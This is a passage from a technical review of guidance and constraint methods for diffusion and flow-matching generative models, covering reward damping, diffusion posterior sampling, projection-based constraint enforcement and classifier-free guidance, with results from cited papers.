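The reward here is a smooth function with no hidden weak spots, and it measures exactly what the user asked for. One-guess guidance still games it. The tilted distribution balances reward against a penalty of 1/λ for each unit of KL distance from the base model, and one-guess guidance moves the samples too far for the reward they gain. In one of the paper's tests, the data are two-dimensional with a variance of 0.5 in each direction, the target is 2.5 from the mean, and λ = 3. The formulas give an average reward of −0.64 for exact guidance and −0.38 for one guess. The reward rises by 0.26 but the penalty rises by 2.4,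 so the result is much worse by the standard that defines the tilted distribution.

### More guesses

Averaging over k guesses brings the estimate to exact guidance as k grows without limit, but Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that it gets there slowly. Going from one guess to k guesses shifts any finished sample by at most a constant times √(log k), so going from 8 guesses to 64 raises that bound by only 41%.

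The logarithm arises because exp(λ r) gives most of the weight to the best guesses, so the estimate can reflect outcomes only as far out as the best guess. On average, the best of k normal draws lies at most √(2 log k) standard deviations from the mean. This limit is 2.0 standard deviations for 8 guesses and 3.7 for 1,000. It does not depend on a, but the overshoot grows in proportion to the distance between μ and a. For a distant target, the number of guesses needed therefore grows exponentially with the square of that distance.

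### Reward damping

In the Gaussian case there is a cheaper correction. Since the guidance is too strong by a known factor, one can divide by it. Dandapanthula and Boffi replace λ with

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λw_t), where w_t = σ²(1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the data and w_t is the variance that remains at time t. The schedule starts at λ/(1 + 2λσ²) and rises to λ at the end. For normally distributed data with equal variance in all directions, the schedule gives exact guidance from a single guess.

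A smaller constant λ cannot reproduce the tilted distribution. At κ = 1, cutting λ to 44% of its value puts the mean in the right place but leaves 41% of the variance instead of 33%. The exact result also requires adding a particular amount of fresh noise during sampling, enough to make the finished sample independent of the starting noise. Common samplers add less, and Dandapanthula and Boffi show that this shifts the mean too little and leaves too much variance. Adding less noise therefore partly offsets the overshoot but still does not produce the tilted distribution.

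Real data are not normally distributed, so in practice σ has to be tuned. On two-dimensional mixtures with tilted, unequal or off-centre clusters, damping restored much of the lost spread. It only partly corrected the problem when the reward had two peaks. Damping also does little to help samples reach a distant cluster with a higher reward. Choosing among several finished samples works better for that.

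Dandapanthula and Boffi then tried damping on FLUX.1-dev, an image generator with 12 billion parameters. With blueness as the reward, one-guess guidance turned a picture of an artist by candlelight into a flat blue image without the artist or the candles, and removed the orange from a fox's fur. The damped images were still very blue, but they kept the artist, the warm candlelight and the orange fur. A second reward was the average brightness inside a circle at the top right minus the brightness elsewhere. One-guess guidance raised this reward by removing a welder from the scene, while damping kept him in it.

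The third reward was ImageReward, a preference score. With ordinary guidance, an archaeologist lacked the brush the prompt asked for, and a miner appeared in a single dramatic scene instead of the split scene the prompt described. Ordinary guidance also brightened the lamps in a market but left everything else dull. The damped versions included the brush and the split scene, and brightened the market more evenly.

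These results are mostly pictures, with four images per condition, so they illustrate the effect but don't show how often it occurs. The damped and undamped runs also differed in guidance strength. The usual damped run had λ = 100 and σ = 0.1, which keeps λ_t between 33 and 48 until t = 0.9. For the archaeologist, σ was 0.15 and λ_t stayed near 18 for the first half of generation, while the undamped runs used 100 and 50. Some of the improvement may therefore come from weaker guidance rather than the shape of the schedule.

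The only numbers for FLUX.1 come from a fourth reward, the probability that a picture clearly shows a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE", as estimated by a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Over 20 images per condition, the average was 0.78 without guidance, 0.63 with one guess, 0.78 with eight guesses and 0.83 with damping. One-guess guidance therefore lowered the score it was meant to raise. Damping clearly beat one-guess guidance, but its lead over no guidance is within the margin of error. The eight-guess run used half the λ of the one-guess run, so the extra guesses alone do not explain its gain.

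### Diffusion posterior sampling

The most widely studied method that scores the predicted clean sample is diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which Hyungjin Chung and colleagues introduced for inverse problems. An inverse problem involves recovering an image from an incomplete or noisy measurement y, such as a blurred photograph or the raw signal from an MRI scanner. A known function A turns an image into the measurement it would produce without noise. The posterior is the probability distribution over images given y. If the noise is normal with variance τ², the posterior is a tilted distribution with r(x) = −|A(x) − y|² and λ = 1/(2τ²).

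At each step, DPS does the following:

1. It takes an ordinary step of the base model.
2. It computes the predicted clean sample x̂_1 from x_t, and from it the expected measurement A(x̂_1).
3. It computes the gradient of the mismatch |A(x̂_1) − y| with respect to x_t, going back through the model.
4. It subtracts ζ times this gradient from the new state, where ζ is a guidance scale that users tune for each problem.

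As *Denoising Diffusion with Progressive Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out, this sets the spread of possible finished samples to zero, which may make DPS sensitive to the measurement noise and the step size. In the Gaussian example, setting λ = 1/(2τ²) turns the factor 1 + 2λw into 1 + w/τ². If a pixel's final value still has a variance w of 0.25 and the measurement noise has a variance τ² of 0.01, guidance based on the squared mismatch is 26 times as strong as it should be. If the noise variance is 1, the guidance is 25% too strong.

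Measurements on artificial data follow this pattern. *Enhancing Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems with Covariance-Aware Posterior Sampling* (2024) compares samples with the true posterior for mixtures of normal distributions in eight dimensions, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions match. With one measurement and a noise level τ of 0.01, the distance was 5.7 for DPS and 1.5 for ΠGDM, a method that allows for some spread. At a noise level of 1, it was 0.9 for both.

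### Sampler or maximiser

Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* that DPS, despite being named for sampling the posterior, behaves more like a maximiser, which returns the single most probable image. They tested DPS on 512 × 512-pixel ImageNet photographs, reconstructing each from a copy shrunk eightfold. For comparison, they used StableSR, a diffusion model trained for this task, and treated its score function as close to the correct one.

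At most settings, the DPS estimate of the score function was farther from StableSR's than the base model's was, although the base model ignores the measurement altogether. They also ran a check that needs no reference model. The average of a score function over its own distribution must be zero, because the total probability is always 1. They measured the size of this average over 1,000 samples at the first step:

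| Method | FID | Average of the score function |
|---|---|---|
| DPS, ζ = 0.05 | 131.0 | 0.41 |
| DPS, ζ = 0.3 | 150.5 | 0.51 |
| DPS, ζ = 1.2 | 133.0 | 1.47 |
| DPS, ζ = 4.8 | 58.5 | 5.86 |
| StableSR | 29.1 | 0.39 |

The base model averaged 0.40, so a trained network achieves about 0.4 in practice. DPS matched that average only at settings where the reconstructions were poor. The one setting that worked had an average fifteen times larger, so its success cannot come from estimating the score function well.

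The samples also varied little. Over 50 DPS reconstructions of the same image, the standard deviation of a pixel averaged 0.045. Xu and colleagues report 0.394 for StableSR, but this may be a misprint, because the same figure, to four decimal places, appears as StableSR's score average in another of their tables. Their sample images do show much less variety from DPS than from StableSR. When they changed the algorithm to maximise explicitly, with several gradient steps at each noise level, its results improved, which also fits their hypothesis.

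A later analysis explains part of this behaviour. Porteous, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling*, work out which distribution the usual DPS update aims for. The update uses the plain mismatch instead of its square and does not shrink when the sampler takes smaller steps. With the standard schedule of 1,000 steps, the target is the base distribution multiplied by

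exp( −18,000 ζ |A(x) − y| )

where ζ is usually between 0.2 and 1. At ζ = 1, increasing the mismatch by just 0.001 makes an image about 66 million times less probable. Even a perfect sampler would return very similar images from such a target, so the low variety cannot all be due to scoring a guess.

Porteous and colleagues also isolate the error that does come from the guess, by using the correct squared mismatch and exact score functions. They start from a series of densities, p_t(x_t) exp(λ r(x̂_1)), that leads from pure noise to the true posterior. To follow it exactly, a sampler would have to move samples, copy some and delete others, but DPS only moves them. Adding up the missing copies and deletions over all the routes to a finished sample gives the exact factor by which DPS produces that sample too often or too rarely.

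For linear measurements, DPS gives roughly the same result as sampling correctly with the measurement noise set too low. In one example, the data form two clusters, centred at heights of about 3.4 and −4.9, and a noisy measurement gives a height of 0. Each cluster holds about half of the true posterior. DPS put about 99% of its samples in the nearer cluster and shifted the samples in both clusters toward 0.

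"Maximiser" is still only a loose description. In the Gaussian example with κ = 1, the most probable point of the tilted distribution is 67% of the way to the target, but guidance from the predicted clean sample centres the samples at 108%. The samples also keep 14% of the data's variance, whereas a maximiser would return the same point every time.

*Local MAP Sampling for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg, 2026) distinguishes updates that move toward the average finished sample given both x_t and y from updates that move toward the most probable one. The two agree when the distribution of finished samples given x_t and y is normal, and usually differ otherwise. Zhang and colleagues describe DPS as the averaging kind. In a two-dimensional test, it left more samples than their maximising method did in the empty region between clusters, which a true maximiser would avoid. But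 their description assumes the correct average, which DPS in practice only approximates from one guess. There is strong evidence that practical DPS returns too little variety, but that does not show that it finds the most probable image.

### Failures on easy problems

Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026) show in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* that such errors can occur even when A is simple and only one image fits the measurement. They replace the data distribution with a list of examples drawn from it. The finished samples compatible with x_t are then the examples on the list, each with a known weight, so a formula gives the exact posterior at every noise level. They can therefore check a sampler against this posterior throughout generation, not only at the end.

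In three of their tests, the measurement was linear and the true posterior had a single peak, although the data had several. DPS had the wrong variance throughout generation and the wrong mean midway through, but its final mean was right. This matters for a learned model because DPS passes through states that are rare in training, where the network's predictions are less reliable. The tests used exact score functions, so they don't include this extra source of error.

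DPS can also produce peaks that the posterior does not have. *Improving Diffusion Inverse Problem Solving with Decoupled Noise Annealing* (2024) describes a two-dimensional test in which the data had two clusters but the posterior had only one. Over 100 runs of 200 steps each, DPS samples ended in two separate places.

Methods that allow for the missing spread can overestimate it. Burns and Fridovich-Keil found this in linear tests of ΠGDM and a similar method, where some samples landed in clusters that contradicted the measurement. They warn that in MRI such an error could remove a tumour from the image, and that a person could not easily spot the error in the raw signal.

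With nonlinear measurements, DPS missed peaks of the posterior or added false ones in all six tests. Tuning ζ improved several results, for example by restoring a missing peak or correcting the balance between two peaks. Tuning did not remove every false peak, and setting ζ too high sometimes sent all the samples to a single false peak.

### Where one guess is enough

Despite these failures, scoring one guess often works. Burns and Fridovich-Keil note that DPS samples are often of high quality and that researchers use such methods widely in imaging and the physical sciences. The analyses above suggest that we can expect this when the reward is nearly linear over the possible outcomes and the guidance is weak, when the measurement is noisy, or when generation is almost finished. Whether the method is adequate also depends on what the user needs. Someone who wants one plausible sharp photograph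 may not mind that 50 runs give almost the same one, but that similarity would mislead a doctor who uses the variation between runs to judge uncertainty.

Kim added a single guided step at different noise levels in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 and measured the change in the preference score HPSv2. A DPS step raised the score less than half as much at high noise as at low noise. Kim's own method scores a slightly less noisy state, one sampler step ahead, and carries the gradient back to x_t. Its results were best when that state had 60% to 80% of the current noise. Both findings concern how efficiently guidance raises preference scores, so they do not show that the images looked better.

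Late guidance causes another problem when the measurement must match almost exactly. The gradient of a plain mismatch does not shrink as the mismatch approaches zero. In one dimension, the update subtracts a fixed amount from any positive number and adds it to any negative one, so the number eventually jumps back and forth across zero. Porteous and colleagues found this in DPS runs on handwritten digits, where the last few states alternated between two patterns. Smaller sampling steps do not help, because the size of the correction does not depend on the step size. Users often switch guidance off before the end to avoid these jumps, but Porteous and colleagues show that this adds a further bias to the finished samples.

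## Forcing unfinished samples to satisfy a constraint

Following a gradient can lower a constraint residual but rarely brings it to exactly zero, which many scientific uses require. For example, the charges in a neutral molecule must cancel, and a simulated fluid must not gain or lose mass. Some samplers therefore project the sample, which means replacing it with the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. If a sampler ends with an exact projection, its output always passes the constraint check. Many samplers also project earlier, while the sample still contains noise, even though the constraint describes only finished samples.

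### What a constraint implies for noisy samples

Suppose the numbers in every finished sample add up to b. On the straight-line path, the numbers in an intermediate state add up to t × b plus (1 − t) times the sum of the noise. This total equals b only if the noise also happens to add up to b. Intermediate states generally violate curved constraints too. If every number in a finished sample is −1 or +1, then x² = 1 for each number, but at t = 0.5 the average of x² is only (1 − t)² + t² = 0.5.

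There is still a correct way to steer noisy states toward a constraint. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe (2026), in *Predict-Project-Renoise*, derive the score function that a sampler needs in order to produce only finished samples in a feasible set C:

∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log P(x_1 ∈ C | x_t)

The second term pushes x_t toward states that are more likely to finish in C, but it does not require x_t itself to be in C. It is the exact guidance term for a tilt that gives samples weight 1 inside C and 0 outside, and it is just as hard to compute for real data.

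### The two-point example

In the earlier example, the data are −1 or +1 with equal probability. If we add the constraint x² = 1, every finished sample already satisfies it. P(x_1 ∈ C | x_t) is therefore 1 for every x_t, so the extra term is zero and a correct sampler would leave the base model unchanged.

Now consider the state x_t = 0.1 at t = 0.5. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the finished sample is +1:

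P(x_1 = +1 | x_t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2t x_t / (1 − t)²))

For x_t = 0.1, the probability of finishing at 1 is 60%. Moving the state to the nearest feasible point, which is 1, raises that probability to 98%. A sampler that exactly reverses the noising process would finish at −1 in 40% of runs from the original state, but in only 2% from the moved one. Every finished sample passes the constraint check, so the check cannot detect this change.

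Projection also removes the noise that the base model's inputs normally contain at t = 0.5. This is hard to see with a single number, because x_t = 1 is a fairly ordinary noisy state. With 10,000 numbers, the average of x² in a real noisy state is about 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.006. In a projected state it is exactly 1, about 80 standard deviations higher. The network wasn't trained on such inputs, so its prediction may be poor.

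Projecting at every step can also change the proportions of the finished samples. Suppose −1 makes up 90% of the data and +1 makes up 10%, and a deterministic sampler takes 100 steps with the exact velocity, projecting after each one. After the first step, the state is almost pure noise, so the projection sends nearly half of the runs to +1. The velocity pulls these runs back toward −1, but a single step moves them by at most about 0.02, and the next projection returns them to +1. Every finished sample therefore satisfies the constraint, but about half are +1, five times the correct share. Projecting only the finished sample would keep the share at about 10%.

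Image generators such as Stable Diffusion generate a compressed code that a decoder turns into a picture. *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models* (Zampini, Christopher and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that decodes the noisy code during sampling, measures how far the resulting picture violates the constraint, and adjusts the code by gradient steps. This method still applies a rule for finished pictures to a noisy state, although Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe suggest that the decoder may correct some of the damage.

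### Projecting the prediction and adding noise back

A sampler can instead project the predicted clean sample x̂_1, for which the constraint at least makes sense. In the two-point example with equal shares, the state 0.1 has a predicted clean sample of about 0.2, which projection moves to 1. The sampler can then return to t = 0.5 by mixing the projected sample with fresh noise in equal parts. The new state has the right amount of noise, and its chance of finishing at +1 averages 78%. This is closer than 98% to the correct 60%, but still too high, because projection always moves to the nearer outcome. A correct method would choose +1 60% of the time and −1 40%.

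Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe prove that a sampler can reach the correct distribution at a given noise level by repeating two operations: draw a feasible finished sample at random from those compatible with x_t, then add noise to it. Such a draw is impractical for real data, so their algorithm, Predict-Project-Renoise (PPR), replaces it with a single guess. At each noise level, PPR does the following:

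1. It takes an ordinary step of the base model.
2. It adjusts x_t with up to eight optimiser iterations to make the constraint error of x̂_1 as small as possible.
3. It adds fresh noise to the new x̂_1, which brings the state back to the same noise level.
4. It repeats the adjustment and the fresh noise a chosen number of times.

PPR adjusts x_t and then uses the base model to recompute x̂_1. Adjusting x̂_1 directly takes less compute, but it may change only the values that the constraint applies to. For example, if a constraint fixes a wave's value at one moment, the wave may jump to that value without any matching change in the moments that follow.

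Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe tested this on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which produces chaotic waves. The constraint specified the sine of the wave at 3 of 128 moments, and the sampler had to fill in the rest. They counted a sample as feasible if its constraint error was below 0.0004. The comparison included constrained posterior sampling, which projects x̂_1 directly; the gradient-guided methods DPS and DiffusionPDE; and trust sampling, which takes several gradient steps at each noise level.

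| Method | Feasible samples | Error against the true wave | Measure of sudden jumps (ideal: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | 82.7% | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| Trust sampling | 0.0% | 0.61 | 2.0 |
| DiffusionPDE | 8.2% | 1.04 | 2.8 |
| DPS | 0.0% | 1.09 | 17.1 |
| Constrained posterior sampling | 0.0% | 1.18 | 4.5 |

PPR did best on every measure, but trust sampling came second in accuracy even though none of its samples were feasible. A method can therefore do well on either compliance or quality without doing well on the other.

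Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe also removed parts of PPR one at a time. Without fresh noise, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky runs diverged. When they kept the fresh noise but adjusted x̂_1 directly, the waves had sharp jumps and none was feasible. This is good evidence that PPR needs both parts, but it does not directly test plain projection of x_t. Their comparison includes a projection method that did badly, but they describe it once as projecting x_t and once as projecting x̂_1, so it is unclear which one the result applies to.

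On two-dimensional data, PPR improved compliance with the constraints much more than it improved sample quality. Over 24 combinations of data and constraint, 79% of its samples were feasible, against 32% for constrained posterior sampling. To measure quality, Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe linked each point to its nearest neighbours and calculated the share of links that joined a generated point to a correct one. This share should be 0.5 if the two distributions match. It was 0.375 for PPR and 0.373 for constrained posterior sampling.

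A test with a global weather model shows the drawback of replacing a random draw with one guess. The constraint fixed the weather at noon, and each method generated 32 versions of the surrounding 24 hours. The average of PPR's versions had a temperature error of 1.40 degrees, against 1.54 for the best competing method. But the spread of PPR's versions was only 0.59 times their error, compared with 0.75 for that competitor and an ideal of 1. PPR was therefore more overconfident, as one would expect if it varies its guesses too little.

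### Constraints that tighten over time

*Chance-Constrained Flow Matching for High-Fidelity Constraint-Aware Generation* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) still projects x_t, but onto a larger set that shrinks to the feasible set by t = 1. The set comes from the equation for the straight-line path. If Z is the noise in x_t, the finished sample is (x_t − (1 − t)Z)/t. Once a projection has moved x_t, the noise that started the run no longer fits this equation. The method therefore treats Z as a new draw from a standard normal distribution and requires the finished sample to satisfy the constraint with a probability of at least α = ½tⁿ, where n controls how quickly the set tightens.

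For the simple limit x_1 ≤ b, this becomes

x_t ≤ t b − (1 − t) Φ⁻¹(α)

where Φ⁻¹(α) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability α. With b = 0 and n = 1, the limit on x_t is 1.48 at t = 0.1, 0.34 at t = 0.5 and 0.01 at t = 0.9. Consider a finished sample exactly at the limit, x_1 = 0. At t = 0.1, only 5% of its noisy versions lie above 1.48, so the method rarely moves them, while plain projection onto x_t ≤ 0 would move half.

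The formula is exact for one-sided linear limits. An equation such as x_1 = 1 has zero probability while any noise remains, so equations need a further approximation. The method also ignores the information x_t contains about its own noise, so it does not reproduce the exact guidance term.

Liang and colleagues first tested it on two-dimensional data for which they knew the correct distribution. The data formed two round clusters, and the constraint required each point to lie on one of two vertical lines. They measured the error in the share of samples on each line and the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far the samples would have to move to match the correct distribution.

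| Method | Distance from the correct distribution | Error in each line's share |
|---|---|---|
| Project x_t at every step | 1.026 | 0.231 |
| Project the predicted clean sample | 2.695 | 0.152 |
| Project only the end point | 0.671 | 0.080 |
| Tightening sets | 0.412 | 0.025 |

All four methods put their samples on the lines, so they differ only in how they distribute the samples. Given the density of the two clusters, the left line should receive about 23% of them. Moving each finished point to the nearer line gives it about 15%, which matches the reported error of 0.080. Projecting at every step has an error of 0.231, so it gave the left line either no samples or twice its correct share. Twice the share is more likely, because the first projection acts on noise centred between the lines, much as in the two-point example.

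The next three tasks were harder. In the first two, reaction–diffusion and Navier–Stokes, the samplers had to generate solutions of physical equations from a given starting condition while conserving total mass. Quality was measured by the error in the average solution. In the third, the samplers had to generate videos of an object falling in the Moon's gravity, using a model trained only on the Earth's gravity.

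| Task and measure (lower is better) | No constraint | Project x_t every step | Project predicted clean sample | Tightening sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction–diffusion: starting-condition error | 0.082 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaction–diffusion: error in the average | 0.053 | 0.081 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Navier–Stokes: starting-condition error | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Navier–Stokes: error in the average | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
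| Moon gravity: error in the motion | 278 | 0.83 | not tested | 0.01 |
| Moon gravity: FID | 17.0 | 27.2 | not tested | 26.8 |

Projecting x_t at every step gave the worst average on reaction–diffusion and the second best on Navier–Stokes. The starting conditions were perfect in both cases. The Navier–Stokes constraints are all linear, while mass conservation in the reaction–diffusion problem is nonlinear. This may explain the difference, but the two problems also differ in size and in how far the test cases depart from the training data.

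The ranking of the other methods also varied, with projection of the predicted clean sample helping on reaction–diffusion but doing worse than no constraint on Navier–Stokes. *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching* (Christopher, Warner and Fioretto, 2026) also reports a higher error for the Navier–Stokes average with projection (0.288) than without (0.198). Liang and colleagues blame inaccurate predictions of the clean sample in high dimensions, which the sampler carries into later steps.

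In the Moon videos, both constrained methods corrected the motion but made the pictures worse. Liang and colleagues explain that projection moves the object to where the Moon's gravity would put it, and the base model then pulls it partly back toward an Earth-like path, leaving a faint ghost in the background. Tightening the constraint gradually did little to fix this because the model had never learned the required motion. Choosing a method by FID alone would have meant choosing the unconstrained one, which had the best score but the wrong physics.

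The gain was clearer in molecular docking, which predicts how a small molecule fits into a protein. With one sample and ten steps for each of 363 test cases, 78.8% of the poses made with tightening sets passed a standard suite of physical plausibility checks, compared with 56.2% for projection at every step and 57.9% for FlexDock, an existing docking system. All three methods were similarly accurate, with about 32% of poses within 2 ångströms of the true position.

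Liang and colleagues also give a reason to avoid early corrections. They prove an upper bound on how far the corrections can move a finished sample from where the unconstrained sampler would have put it. Each correction contributes to the bound in proportion to its size times a factor that is largest for the earliest steps. If the velocities at any two states differ by at most twice the distance between the states, this factor is about 7.4 for the first of many steps and 1 for the last. Because this is only an upper bound, it doesn't show that early corrections always do more harm. It also measures distance from the unconstrained samples, which may not satisfy the constraint.

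### Keeping the noise level plausible

A sampler can also follow the gradient of a constraint error while checking that x_t still looks like a normal noisy state. The length of the noise is a convenient check. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 numbers, and a standard normal vector of that size has a length of about √196,608 = 443, give or take 0.7. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CCS*, give a general bound that puts the squared length within 2.5% of its expected value more than 99.9% of the time in 50,000 dimensions.

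*Constrained Diffusion with Trust Sampling*, by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, uses this length as a stopping rule. At each noise level, trust sampling takes several gradient steps on the loss of x̂_1, up to a maximum set by a schedule. The paper recommends fewer steps early on, when the Jensen gap makes the loss less reliable. Sampling also moves on to the next noise level early if the noise that the base model predicts in x_t becomes too long. For face images, length limits of 440 to 442 worked well. A value slightly below 443 is to be expected, because the predicted noise is an average over many possibilities, and averaging shortens it.

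When enlarging ImageNet photographs fourfold, trust sampling achieved an FID of 55.2, against 111.5 for DPS. For faces, the scores were 17.0 and 29.5. These comparisons don't include constraint error, so they don't show how closely the results match the small originals. In an ablation on 100 faces, trust sampling without its stopping rule had an FID of 34.9, compared with 64.7 for DPS. Adding the rule cut network evaluations from 600 to 497 but raised FID to 37.5. The better images therefore seem to come from the extra gradient steps and their schedule rather than from the stopping rule.

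Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance with Spherical Gaussian Constraint for Conditional Diffusion*, fix the length of each step instead of checking it afterwards. In a sampler that adds fresh noise, the next state is normally μ + σε, where μ is the average next state predicted by the base model and σ is the size of the noise. In n dimensions, nearly all such states lie close to a sphere of radius √n σ around μ. The point on this sphere that lowers the loss fastest is

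μ − √n σ g/‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the loss. However strong the gradient is, the sampler moves exactly as far from μ as ordinary noise would. To keep some variety, Yang and colleagues mix this direction with random noise and rescale the result to the same length. They still report that their method reduces variety, because guidance replaces part of the noise.

This spherical constraint restricts the noise level, not the data, so it does not make any sample feasible. It still helped DPS a great deal on faces, lowering FID from 39.4 to 30.3 for enlarging small images and from 44.1 to 28.2 for removing blur. The difference was larger with few steps. When filling in missing pixels in 20 steps, DPS reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, of 12.1 decibels, against 27.5 with the constraint. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small guidance steps that DPS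 needs to avoid artefacts. In another test, projecting the output of DPS onto the sphere let them use steps 100 times larger without visible artefacts.

However, a step can have the right length and still not look like noise. In 196,608 dimensions, random noise typically has a component of about 1 along any direction chosen in advance. The formula above gives a component of 443 along the gradient. A mix of 90% random noise and 10% gradient, rescaled to the right length, still has a component of about 49. A strong pattern can therefore pass a test of noise length, including the one in trust sampling.

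Experiments on human motion suggest that this matters. Huang and colleagues used several methods to generate movements that follow a given path, either for the whole body or for the right hand and left foot. They computed FID from the features of a network trained on motion. The comparison included LGD, which averages the loss over many random guesses of the finished sample.

| Method | Body path: FID | Body path: error | Hand and foot: FID | Hand and foot: error |
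|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 543 | 13 cm | 605 | 12 cm |
| DPS with spherical constraint | 715 | 2.2 cm | 866 | 3.5 cm |
| LGD, 100 guesses | 579 | 0.6 cm | 732 | 5.2 cm |
| Trust sampling | 562 | 2.6 cm | 694 | 3.8 cm |

The spherical constraint gave the smallest error on the hand-and-foot task and the second smallest on the body path, but it produced the least realistic movements on both. This looks like score gaming, but the direction of the steps may not be the cause, because the spherical constraint also allows much stronger guidance. Trust sampling balanced error and realism better, though the stopping rule had no significant effect on these tasks.

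### How often to intervene

Even gentle corrections may need some time between them. *Generating Detailed Character Motion from Blocking Poses* (Goel, Tevet and colleagues, 2025) studies this in character animation. Animators often begin with a few rough poses that specify only some joints and approximate timing. One diffusion model generates a full movement from these poses. At regular intervals, a second model that is not given the poses proposes a more natural version of each one. The method blends each rough pose with its proposed version and gives the result to the first model as its new input.

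Refining the input every 100 denoising steps and blending both versions equally gave motion with an FID of 0.038, compared with 0.077 without refinement. Blending the second model's motion into the output at the posed moments, instead of refining the input, gave an FID of 0.146 and far more jitter. As with the waves, changing only certain moments caused visible jumps before and after them.

Goel and colleagues then varied the interval between refinements from 500 steps down to 1. As refinements became more frequent, quality first improved, then got worse. They attribute the decline to the model having too few denoising steps between refinements to make good predictions, which is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Shorter intervals also mean more refinements in total. If each refinement starts from the pose the last one produced, as their formula suggests, less of the original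 pose remains each time. With a blend that keeps 85% each time, about 20% of the original pose remains after ten refinements and almost none after 100. Změning only the spacing while keeping the number of refinements fixed would test their explanation.

The experiment also changes the input poses rather than x_t, so it does not show what happens when a sampler removes noise from an intermediate state. It does suggest that applying a correction a few times can help, but repeating it too often can hurt.

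### When early enforcement helps

Projecting only the finished sample avoids disturbing the base model, but it can turn a plausible sample into an implausible one. Suppose a model generates two quantities that must add up to zero. The first averages 2 with a variance of 1, and the second averages 0 with a variance of 0.01. Projection moves the sample (2, 0) to the nearest pair that satisfies the constraint, (1, −1), which puts the second quantity ten standard deviations from its average. *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (Li, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction that takes the variances into account. It gives about (0.02, −0.02), the most probable pair that adds up to zero.

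Enforcing the constraint earlier can avoid such results, because the base model can still adjust the rest of the sample. The clearest evidence is the two-line experiment, in which tightening sets came closer to the correct distribution than end-point projection did. Tightening sets barely changed the earliest states and corrected later ones more strongly, which delayed the choice between the lines.

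However, this test is two-dimensional, and Liang and colleagues' main comparisons, on docking, physical equations and falling objects, do not include projecting only the end point. Two separate lines are also a hard case for end-point projection. Liang and colleagues cite a theorem for convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. Projecting finished samples onto such a set never increases their Wasserstein distance from a target distribution that lies within it, although the samples may still end up in improbable places.

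Even plain projection of x_t can beat a model without constraints. Christopher and colleagues applied it to wind fields and images of porous rock. For wind, it lowered the error in the average from 0.0505 to 0.0485, the error in the variance from 0.485 to 0.413, and the violation of the required correlations from 0.51 to 0.003. For rock, it lowered the image error from 0.451 to 0.432 and satisfied the porosity constraint exactly.

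Pure noise comes unusually close to satisfying the rock constraint, which fixes the share of pixels with values below zero, for example at 0.5. About half of the pixels in pure noise are below zero. In a 256 × 256 image, the share typically misses 0.5 by about 0.2 percentage points, so an early projection needs to change only about 130 of the 65,536 pixels. In the two-point example, by contrast, the projection changes every number and removes all the noise. How far ordinary noisy samples are from satisfying a constraint may therefore matter more than whether a sampler enforces it early.

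Restoring the noise also seems to change how often a sampler should intervene. In preliminary tests, Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe found that applying PPR's corrections at only some steps worsened both compliance and the sample distribution, compared with applying them at every step. PPR adds fresh noise after each correction, so frequent corrections don't leave the state with too little noise. Methods that project x_t without restoring noise have more reason to delay the projection or loosen the constraint.

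Many of these papers say that early projection lowers quality because it pushes x_t into states that the base model did not see in training. The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. Tightening sets make early corrections smaller and rarer, so their success does not show which change matters. In the one-sample docking tests, increasing the steps from 10 to 20 lowered the validity rate from 56.2% to 50.9% with projection at every step, while FlexDock's rose from 57.9% to 60.7%. More projections may have done more damage, but nobody measured whether the intermediate states had become less plausible. A direct test would apply the same corrections at the same steps, with and without restoring the noise. PPR's ablation comes closest, although it adjusts x_t through the base model instead of projecting it.

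Christopher and colleagues tested the related explanation that quality falls because training never includes the projections used in sampling. They also projected the model's predicted clean sample during training and computed the loss after the projection. With the same sampler, the retrained model did better than an ordinary one on 10 of 12 quality measures across six problems. On reaction–diffusion, for example, the error in the average fell from 0.0024 to 0.0017. The retrained model did worse on the average in one fluid problem and on the variance of the wind fields.

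The sampler stayed the same, so the gains must come from the training. But retraining also teaches the model about the constraint, which could improve its predictions even if the projections had never pushed a sample into unfamiliar states. The experiment also projected the predicted clean sample rather than the noisy state x_t, so it does not show how much such training could repair the damage from projecting noisy states.

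## Strong classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance (CFG) uses no outside network and imposes no constraint, but it also makes images worse when the guidance scale ω is high. Ho and Salimans designed it partly to test whether classifier guidance improved FID and Inception Score only by attacking a classifier. CFG improved the same metrics without following any classifier's gradient, so improving them does not require such an attack.

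This leaves open whether classifier guidance owed part of its improvement to such attacks, and whether the metrics are misleading for images made with CFG. The CFG update still tends to push samples toward states that are easy to classify, which Inception Score rewards by design.

Ho and Salimans measured both metrics on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, with 50,000 samples per setting:

| ω | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
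|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 3 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

Inception Score and FID both improve up to ω = 1.3, after which Inception Score keeps improving but FID worsens. At ω = 5, Inception Score is five times its unguided value, while FID is three times as bad as without guidance. Ho and Salimans describe the strongly guided images as individually more faithful but less varied, with saturated colours.

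### The distribution CFG samples from

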